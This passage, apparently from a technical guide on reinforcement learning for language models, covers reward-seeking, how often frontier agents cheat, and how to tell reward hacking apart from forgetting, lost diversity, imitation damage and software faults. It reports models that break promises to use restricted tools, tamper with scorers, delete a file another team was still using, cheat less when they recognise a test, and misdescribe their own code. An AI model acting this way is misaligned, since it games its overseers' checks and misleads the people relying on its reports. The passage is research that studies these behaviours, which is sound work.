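### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

A model that exploits its reward may or may not be taking the grader into account. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward hacking is a way of getting a high score, and a model can do either without the other. The companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a model that has learned to always mark difficult tests as skipped, which it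 can do from habit without reasoning about reward. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes that good behavior is rewarded.

A narrow habit and general reward-seeking need different tests. Removing the reward for a narrow habit should stop it from developing. A reward-seeking model would be more likely to find another exploit, so the test has to change the model's information about the grader.

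Simply describing the grader in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards a behavior $f$ while the developer prefers the opposite. For the other, they said the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is then

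$$\text{grader gap} = P(f \mid \text{grader wants } f) - P(f \mid \text{developer wants } f).$$

Mentioning a behavior often in the training documents could by itself make the behavior more common. Both copies of the model are trained on documents about the same two behaviors, so comparing them removes much of that effect.

The researchers compared checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task turned out to be impossible without it.

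| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Reading documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task only slightly reduced how often the late checkpoint broke its promise. Reading documents in which the grader rewards honesty had a large effect, which fits the idea that the model already expected a reward for finishing. A second honesty test showed the same pattern. On coding tasks, the grader gap also tended to grow during training, though the amount varied by task.

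Reward hacking and reward-seeking seem to occur together in some models. On a test of coding style, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to hack rewards had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A version of Kimi K2.5 with a weaker tendency to hack changed much less. The o3 results come from checkpoints without safety training, so they don't measure how released models behave.

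### How often current models cheat

The newest models from some companies rarely cheat in tests. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test covers 25 scenarios, and each model's score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

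The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others reported by InternetUA:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates, although The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reported that this OpenAI model had set a record for cheating on a different set of software tests earlier in 2026. Small differences at the top of the table mean little, because a model that cheated in only one run, out of five runs in each of 25 scenarios, would score 0.8%.

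Low rates on one test also don't show that a model has stopped cheating elsewhere. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it, and that models did not reliably report it. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the institute had tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. Those tests predate the models at the top of Gray Swan's table, so both results may be right.

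A harder problem is that a model may behave better because it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line only lowered the rate from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with one environment, and peralice calls the findings tentative, but it shows why a developer should measure cheating both with and without signs of a test.

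Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's unfinished benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. At first, some of Fable 5.2's cases looked like grader mistakes, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. But the numbers in the code differed slightly from those in the descriptions, which changed what the solutions did.

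## Separating a faulty reward from other causes

A model can exploit a flaw in its reward even when most of its decline has another cause. Training on a reward changes weights that all of the model's skills share, and it makes the answers less varied. It also often follows a stage of imitation training, which can itself do damage, and it runs on complicated software, which can have bugs. Any of these can lower a score even when the reward is sound. To tell them apart, a developer has to change one possible cause at a time and keep the rest of the training run the same.

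### Forgetting

The training objective averages both the reward and the KL penalty over the training prompts. If those prompts are all medical questions, the objective doesn't penalize the policy for changing its answers to physics questions. Training can still change those answers because the same weights produce both kinds. Skills that the training data doesn't exercise can therefore decline, which researchers call forgetting.

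The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which scored lower on some public benchmarks after fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues called this drop an "alignment tax". Mixing pre-training text into the fine-tuning reduced the drop without changing the reward model, which suggests that it came more from a lack of training on the tested skills than from errors in the reward.

A model can forget skills even when it is fine-tuned without a reward. As a control, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3 to imitate good answers to medical, science, writing and dialogue prompts. Scores for writing, dialogue and HealthBench rose. But the 8-billion-parameter model fell 12.0 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and the 4-billion-parameter model fell 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Both drops are more than three standard errors for tests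 of that size. Because the training data included medicine, the MedQA result suggests that a model can get worse at answering exam questions in a subject while it practises giving advice in the same subject.

Policies trained on science prompts with a rubric reward gained 3.6 to 6.9 points on GPQA-Diamond. Comparing them with the imitation model somewhat favours reinforcement learning, because each policy specialised in one subject, while the single imitation model covered all four.

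A gold score that rises on prompts like those in training and falls on unrelated ones suggests a cause other than a faulty reward. To check, the developer can train on the same prompts with a more trusted reward, such as a stronger judge, until the policy has moved about as far from its base as it did in the original run. If the unrelated skills decline just as much, a better reward won't prevent the loss.

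### Lost diversity

A trained model can win when each model gets one attempt at a problem and lose when each gets a hundred. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt will solve it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice, evaluators draw $n$ answers to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and average

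$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

over the problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With two correct answers out of ten, pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or about 0.53.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 10% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 20% to 45%, but pass@50 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

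Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment, they trained the raw model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, rewarding correct final answers, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
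| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

A program checked the answers, so a judge's biases can't explain the decline in the last column. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent, partly at the expense of rarer ones. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as random as the base model's removed only part of the difference.

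Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25, so the model had not solved those 24 only by guessing the right number, as will sometimes happen in 256 attempts. But the size of the loss depends on the algorithm and on how long training lasts. In a comparison of six algorithms, three (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) ended with pass@256 between 69.2 and 69.7 on the same test, no lower than the base model's.

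Two replies disputed the conclusion. Wen and colleagues argued that training makes the reasoning itself valid more often, and Liu and colleagues argued that longer training on varied tasks does add new abilities. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested whether the curves cross and reported that both groups had accepted that they do.

In a crossover, the trained model scores higher than its base model at some small $k$ and lower at some larger $k$. Separate error bars at each $k$ can't establish this, because pass@100 and pass@101 come from almost the same data. Yang instead computed a confidence band for the whole curve of differences between the two models. Among nine public checkpoints with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one showed a crossover, and only narrowly. That result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

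The token limit alone could change the verdict. The table compares DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with its base on the same 1,000 problems:

| Token limit | Base answers cut off | Trained model's answers cut off | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible, but not statistically supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Statistically supported |

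At the lower limits, the base model ran out of tokens on many problems it might have solved, which hid its advantage at large $k$.

On 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell below their base model as the number of attempts increased. DeepScaleR led the base by 7.6 points with one attempt but trailed it by 2.0 points with 128. The first loss came somewhere between 11 and 61 attempts. The results did not support a loss for either of two 7-billion-parameter models.

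The losses came from a few problems. DeepScaleR never solved 33 problems that its base had solved at least once in 128 attempts, and it solved about 12 that the base never had. Leaving out those 33 problems removed the crossover. Nearly all of DeepScaleR's answers to them were complete and readable, and more than half gave the same wrong result. On a similar set of lost problems, Yang gave another model, ProRL, the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution by the base, and ProRL still reached the right answer only 17.2% of the time. Of two problems that the base solved 14 times each in 128 attempts, ProRL solved one 105 times after training and never solved the other.

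In a controlled comparison, four models trained with GRPO from the same base model fell behind it after about 200 attempts. After 4,096 attempts, they still solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, out of 3,000. Each of these gaps was within the margin of error on its own, but all four favored the base model. A model trained by imitation from the same base stayed ahead of it throughout.

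Lost diversity matters when software picks the best of many attempts, or when the model is the starting point for more reinforcement learning, which can reinforce only answers that the model still produces. It can't explain why people prefer the base model's answers when they see only one from each model.

### Damage from imitation

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good answers, so the damage may predate the reward. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, describe such a case in a study first released in November 2026. Their test generates a year of accounts for an invented Brazilian company, plants errors in them and asks an agent to find the errors. A missed error costs an amount based on the legal fine, and a false alarm costs 250 reais of an accountant's time. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to imitate 80 successful audits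 and compared it with the untuned model on five companies:

| Company | Base: correct findings | Base: false alarms | Base: cost in reais | Tuned: findings of any kind | Tuned: cost in reais |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 14,323 | 0 | 55,820 |
| 2 | 1 | 52 | 15,084 | 0 | 2,462 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 25,009 | 0 | 25,009 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1,767 | 0 | 1,767 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 866 | 0 | 866 |
| Average | 0.4 | 10.8 | 11,410 | 0 | 17,185 |

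The tuned model wrote valid tool calls but reported nothing. In one inspected run, 58 of its 60 calls were the same request to list records. It is less clear that it was a worse auditor, because its higher average cost comes entirely from missing one expensive error that the base model happened to find. On the second company, reporting nothing cost much less than raising 52 false alarms.

Reinforcement learning then couldn't change the model's weights, because GRPO's adjusted scores are all zero when every attempt at a task earns the same reward. This happened on all four companies used for training. It also happened when training started from the untuned model, so imitation can't be the only cause.

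A later version of the experiment had the same outcome on 30 companies. The imitating model reported nothing beyond what an automatic check had already found, and further reinforcement learning left its cost unchanged. Theodoro and Theodoro treat all of these results as diagnostic only. One reason is that their software cut off the training examples before the steps in which the expert reports an error and submits the audit. The model may have learned to investigate without reporting because no example included a report, which would be a fault in the data rather than a limit of imitation.

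With little extra work, a developer can check whether the reward caused a drop in performance by scoring the model after every training stage, using both the gold score and a count of basic actions such as findings reported. If performance has already dropped before reinforcement learning begins, the reward didn't cause that drop.

### Software faults

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that two bugs in widely used training software distorted the results of many papers by making their imitation baselines too weak. Those papers had reported that blending imitation with reinforcement learning works better than doing one after the other.

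The first bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. To save memory, training software splits a batch of examples into smaller pieces, adds up their gradients and updates the model's weights once. With one memory-saving option switched on, DeepSpeed silently dropped some of the pieces, so part of each batch had no effect. The second bug, in a framework called OpenRLHF, weighted the losses of different pieces incorrectly. To illustrate this kind of error, suppose one piece has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 2. The correct average is 1.9. Averaging the two averages gives 1.5, because it counts each token in the short piece nine times as much as one in the long piece.

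With the bugs fixed, imitation followed by reinforcement learning matched or beat the blended methods' reported scores on average. On mathematics it beat all of them even with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500. Neither bug stopped training with an error message, so a user could easily have missed them.

Reinforcement learning can also go wrong because, as *FP8-RL* (2026) explains, most systems use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute the weight updates. Even with identical weights, the two programs round numbers differently and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same words. The update then treats answers from one policy as if they had come from another.

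Small differences between the training and sampling programs' log-probabilities can add up over a long answer. If the training program's log-probability is 0.001 higher for every token of a 1,000-token answer, its probability for the whole answer is $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ times the sampling program's. At 0.01 per token, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the differences are randomly positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and a typical size of 0.01 would change the answer's probability by a factor of only about 1.4. The usual correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the two probabilities, with a cap on extreme values.

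*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) attributes the training-inference mismatch to rounding in BF16, the standard number format. It recommends switching to FP16, which is eight times finer because it has 10 bits of precision instead of 7. However, a run in *Beyond Precision* (2026) collapsed in much the same way with FP16 as with BF16, and lowering the learning rate on a schedule tied to answer length stabilised it. Rounding is therefore probably not the whole cause, and a growing mismatch may be partly a symptom of unstable training.

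A mismatch between the program that generates answers and the one that trains the model often makes the proxy reward stall or collapse. A bad reward alone can't explain such a collapse. To check for a mismatch, the developer can run the same answers through both programs with the same weights and compare the log-probabilities at several checkpoints. To confirm that the mismatch caused the collapse, they need to repeat the run, changing only the number format, correction or learning rate.

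### Random rewards as a control

Another way to isolate the reward's effect is to replace the reward with a coin toss and train again. The coin toss does not depend on the answers, so any consistent change in the gold score must come from the rest of the set-up.

In theory nothing should change. If $r$ is random and $b$ is the average reward, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[r-b]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

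The expectation splits into two factors because the reward is independent of the answer. The first factor is zero by the choice of $b$. The second is also zero because the probabilities always sum to one.

*Spurious Rewards* became well known because its results seemed to contradict this. On MATH-500, random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B about three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The paper's low base score inflated both gains, but that doesn't explain why random rewards would help at all. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, notes that the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems, and that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

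One of the three competing explanations in the review involves clipping, a rule in PPO and GRPO that stops an update once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, but a token above 0.83 can never reach it because its probability can't exceed 1. Random updates can therefore raise common tokens more freely than rare ones, which would strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen already tended to reason in the style of code, which happens to work well on these problems.

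The second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The third explanation is that strong models benefit more, since the bias from clipping seems too small to teach the model anything and some models outside the Qwen family also gained. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes random-reward updates with clipping as mainly changing how varied the model's outputs are. The studies used different prompts, settings and models, so none of the explanations is established.

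Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Under random rewards, GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another. RLOO and REBEL, two methods that follow the true gradient more closely, left its performance flat. They also tested GRPO without a language model, on a problem with two equally good choices. GRPO drifted towards whichever choice was more likely at the start, as the account based on clipping would predict.

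The effect of a poor reward also depends on the starting model and the prompt. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage or Method?* that many of the surprising results with poor rewards arise only when the model already does well on the task by pass@k, while ordinary reinforcement learning also worked in harder settings. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo-2 model was trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. The prompt can apparently bring out useful behaviour that random updates then happen to reinforce.

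A control run with random rewards is still useful if it uses the same model, prompts and algorithm as the suspect run. It also needs several seeds, because a single GRPO run can raise or lower the score. If the gold score falls about as much under random rewards, the reward's content didn't cause the drop. If the score stays flat, that is weaker evidence that the reward is at fault. Random updates have no consistent direction and may leave the policy much closer to its base, so forgetting might appear only in the run with the real reward. It therefore helps to train with a more trusted reward as well.

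### One elimination from start to finish

The medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is the most complete attempt to rule out other causes. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps with GRPO and the standard weighted-sum rubric reward, then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each case, much like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

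Chance can't explain a fall of 28 points, because runs with three different seeds scored 24.3, 28.4 and 25.1, and a model with 8 billion parameters also fell, from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the runs, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50, so most of the fall came early.

A faulty judge could have caused the drop in score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both measures, and its agreement with physicians (0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect) was close to the average physician's 0.65. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another company, also scored the trained model lower, at 14.4 compared with 33.7 for the untrained model. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the score fell by only 8.2 points, which suggests that this judge missed some of the same faults as the training judge. When judges compared the answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained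 model in 65.7% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%.

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time:

| Version | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Standard rubric reward | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Different weights for the criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
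| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.01$ | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.04$ | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Length was an obvious possible cause, because the trained model's answers were almost four times as long as the untrained model's. Making them 42% shorter hardly improved the score, but they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this test alone doesn't completely rule out length. However, the models trained with grouped rewards gave longer answers than the shortened version and scored 8 to 10 points higher, so length can't be the main reason for that gap.

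The training data could also have caused the harm. However, training the model to imitate good answers to prompts from the same collection, which covered medicine, science, writing and dialogue, raised its appropriateness score to 66.3, well above the untrained model's. The prompts weren't identical to those in the medical run, but the result makes it unlikely that medical training data itself was the cause.

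A weak KL penalty reduced coverage without improving appropriateness. A strong one restored most of the appropriateness but removed about two thirds of the gain in coverage. The strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point, which limited the damage but did not improve the direction of training.

An edit test on the reward pointed to the direction. The researchers altered the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the change in reward, on a scale of 100:

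| Edit | Standard reward | Same criteria in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 |

If the effects are additive, an answer that drops its key advice but mentions one more item gains about 6 points. The reward had this flaw before training began.

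The decisive experiment kept every criterion word for word and changed only how their verdicts combined. It sorted the criteria into a few groups and gave credit for a group only when the answer met everything in it. If the policy meets criterion $j$ with probability $p_j$, independently of the others, then making criterion $i$ more likely raises the expected reward at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = W \prod_{j \neq i} p_j,$$

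where $W$ is the group's share of the total weight and the product covers the other criteria in the group. Take a group of four equally weighted criteria. Under the usual sum, each one always pays a quarter of $W$. In a group, it pays an eighth of $W$ if the policy meets each of the others half of the time, but 73% of $W$ if it meets each of them 90% of the time. Isolated facts become less profitable and finishing the job becomes more so.

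Grouping raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score recovered slightly more. These runs used the same medical prompts and optimiser as the original, so forgetting and software faults are unlikely to explain the improvement.

The cause of the rest of the loss is less clear. The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group and states what would make an answer fail it. The model trained with it reached 36.8, still 17 points below the base model. ProRubric still adds up credit across groups, so longer answers continued to receive more reward.

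Missing criteria probably explain another part. Adding one criterion to the standard rubric, that the answer be direct, in scope and suited to the person, raised appropriateness to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. Adding it to ProRubric raised the score to 43.1. Some of the gain is to be expected, because the new criterion closely resembles the physicians' criteria. Still, the result fits the view of Mahmoud and colleagues that rubrics leave out important faults, and it suggests that both the choice of criteria and the way they were combined contributed.

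Other subjects did not all show the same reversal. The researchers trained a separate policy for each and measured appropriateness with four general criteria on 200 prompts per subject. The last two columns show how often each judge preferred the untrained model without a rubric, among pairs that it decided:

| Subject | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
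| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Writing improved on every measure. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model overall, though GPT-5.6-luna did so only narrowly. The fall in appropriateness there came mostly from repetition and unneeded material. In science, the trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges disagreed about whether the gain outweighed the loss. The edit test results fit part of this pattern, since naming an item raised the reward most in medicine and had no detectable effect in science or writing. They don't explain why writing improved, because adding unrequested material raised the reward substantially in writing too.

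### Signs of each cause

Several causes can affect the same run, so a match with one row of this table doesn't rule out the others. The entries describe typical cases, and the test in the last column is stronger evidence than the shape of the curves.

| Cause | Proxy reward | Gold score | Agreement across seeds | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Any pattern | Moves up and down around the base score | Seeds disagree about the direction | More seeds, scored on new questions |
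| Measurement error | Usually rises | Falls only with certain prompts, parsers or token limits | Seeds agree, because all take the same faulty test | Rescore both models with a corrected script |
| Over-optimisation | Keeps rising | Rises, then falls | Seeds agree on the shape, less on the timing | Score saved checkpoints and look for an earlier one that beats the base |
| Reward error present from the start | Rises | Falls from the first checkpoints | Seeds agree | Edit the base model's answers, then retrain with only the reward changed |
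| Forgetting | Rises | Rises on prompts like those in training, falls on unrelated skills | Seeds usually agree | Train on the same prompts with a more trusted reward and retest the unrelated skills |
| Lost diversity | Rises | Higher with one attempt, lower with many | Seeds usually agree, but the loss is small | Compare pass@k on the same new problems with a generous token limit |
| Software fault | Often stalls or collapses | Usually falls too, or improves less than it should | Seeds agree for a fixed bug, vary for unstable training | Compare the sampling and training programs' probabilities, then repeat the run with the suspected fault fixed |

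## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

Once developers find the cause of a drop in score, they can choose a remedy for it. Some remedies limit how far training goes, and others change the reward.

| What the tests found | Remedy to try first | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gold score rises, then falls | Keep the checkpoint at the peak | Regular independent evaluation | The peak is barely above the base model |
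| The answers have moved beyond the reward model's training data | A KL penalty, or new comparisons between current answers | Less room to improve, or more labels | The penalty blocks good changes too, or the new labels repeat an old mistake |
| Separately trained reward models disagree about the exploited answers | A cautious ensemble | Several reward models to train and run | Every member makes the same error |
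| The judge or rubric rewards a known fault | Correct the reward and retrain, for example with a stronger judge or regrouped criteria | A new training run | The policy finds another exploit |
| Unrelated skills decline | Mix in data that exercises them | Longer training | Skills that nobody tested still decline |

### Stopping earlier

Keeping an earlier checkpoint is the easiest remedy, but the proxy reward can't show which one to keep. During over-optimisation, the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward comes after the gold score has peaked and is often the last one.

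*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule for stopping training runs early on shared computing clusters. An independent evaluation scores each run at regular intervals. After two consecutive declines, the software stops the run and keeps its best checkpoint. All the runs were simulated. In 60% of the reinforcement-learning runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell. In the rest, it rose until the end.

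| Stopping rule | Hacking runs caught | Share of stops that were correct | Other runs stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 57.0% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point, 65% of the way through | 100% | 57.1% | 64.5% |
| Two declines in the independent score | 99.3% | 98.3% | 1.5% |

The simulation's design largely determines these results. Zhang and colleagues made the training loss level off at about the same time in good and bad runs, so a rule based on the loss had little chance of separating them. Apart from noise, the independent score fell only in the bad runs. When the scores were very noisy, the share of correct stops dropped to 81.1% and the rule based on the independent score caught 69.6% of the hacking runs. The experiment shows that this rule can detect the kind of decline Gao and colleagues measured, but its accuracy on real runs is unknown.

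Unlike the simulated good runs, real runs often level off, and the rule is unreliable on a plateau. If quality is constant and each score has independent noise, three scores in a row will decrease one time in six. Over ten checkpoints, the chance of at least one such sequence is about 77%. A safer rule is to stop when a checkpoint scores below the best one so far by more than two standard errors of the paired difference. Stopping a little late wastes only computing time, provided the developer has saved the earlier checkpoints.

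The evaluations also have to be frequent enough. In the simulation, evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%, because most runs finished before the evaluations could show two declines. If frequent grading by a strong panel is too expensive, the self-internalisation gap is a cheaper signal when the rewards come from a rubric, although it misses anything the rubric leaves out.

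Early stopping can't improve on the best checkpoint from the run. For the legal model whose accuracy fell from the first measurement onward, that checkpoint was the base model.

### The KL penalty

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward is accurate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compared runs with different penalty strengths and found that the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its base. A penalised run levelled off at some divergence, with about the same gold score as an unpenalised run had when it reached that divergence. The penalty therefore had the same effect on quality as stopping early.

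The penalised runs earned a higher proxy reward at the same KL distance. This makes sense, because the penalty pushes the policy to get as much proxy reward as it can from each unit of distance. The gold score was no higher, so the gap between the two scores was wider. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

Later experiments show that a penalty can prevent a bad outcome, but most of them don't contradict this finding. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues found that policies trained with a penalty did far better than those trained without one, but they compared finished policies. An unpenalised run might have done as well if stopped at its peak.

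The best $\beta$ also has to be found separately for each reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving $\beta$. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation with a single reward model, and the policy then gained much less. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) found that tuning $\beta$ improved the gold score, but less than the change to the reward described below.

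A KL penalty can help on some prompts and hurt on others. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained Llama3-8B against a standard reward model with and without the penalty. GPT-4 compared each version with the same opponent, a policy trained on a different reward. On harmlessness prompts, the penalty raised the win rate from 6.5% to 27.3% and cut the loss rate from 69.2% to 25.1%. On helpfulness prompts, the win rate fell from 20.1% to 12.1% and the loss rate rose from 40.5% to 63.1%. Perhaps the starting model was already fairly safe, so staying close to it preserved that safety, while becoming more helpful required a larger change.

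A KL penalty is most useful when training must run unattended or when the policy changes too quickly for evaluations to catch its peak score. If the developer can evaluate often, they can fairly test whether the penalty helps by comparing the penalised run with the best checkpoint of an unpenalised run.

### Doubting the reward

Another approach is to lower the reward for answers that the reward model may be wrong about. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, and tried three ways of combining their scores $R_1, \dots, R_5$. One takes the mean $\bar R$, another takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

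$$R = \bar R - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(R_i - \bar R\big)^2.$$

Three invented answers show how these rules differ, with $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Answer | The five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean with disagreement penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Exploits one model | 6.0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Exploits all five | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

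The mean ranks the answer that exploits one model above the sound answer. The two cautious rules avoid this, but no rule detects an error that all five models share.

The experiments used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and small reward models, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold scores. In one version, Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The cautious rules for combining the ensemble's scores showed no over-optimisation, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy.

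In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented the remaining over-optimisation with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, so in this experiment the policy could safely move further from its base with the ensemble.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) replied in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the members share errors. The arithmetic shows how much this matters. If each of $m$ reward models has errors with variance 1, and any two models' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

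$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}.$$

If the errors of the reward models have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.6, and adding more models can't reduce it below 0.5. Five copies trained on the same labels will all favour long answers if the labels do. Before training an ensemble, a developer can score the known exploits with several existing reward models. If they all rate the exploits highly, an ensemble won't help.

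Miao and colleagues try to remove irrelevant features inside a single reward model. Their method, InfoRM, first compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, $s$, and then predicts the reward from that list. Training maximises

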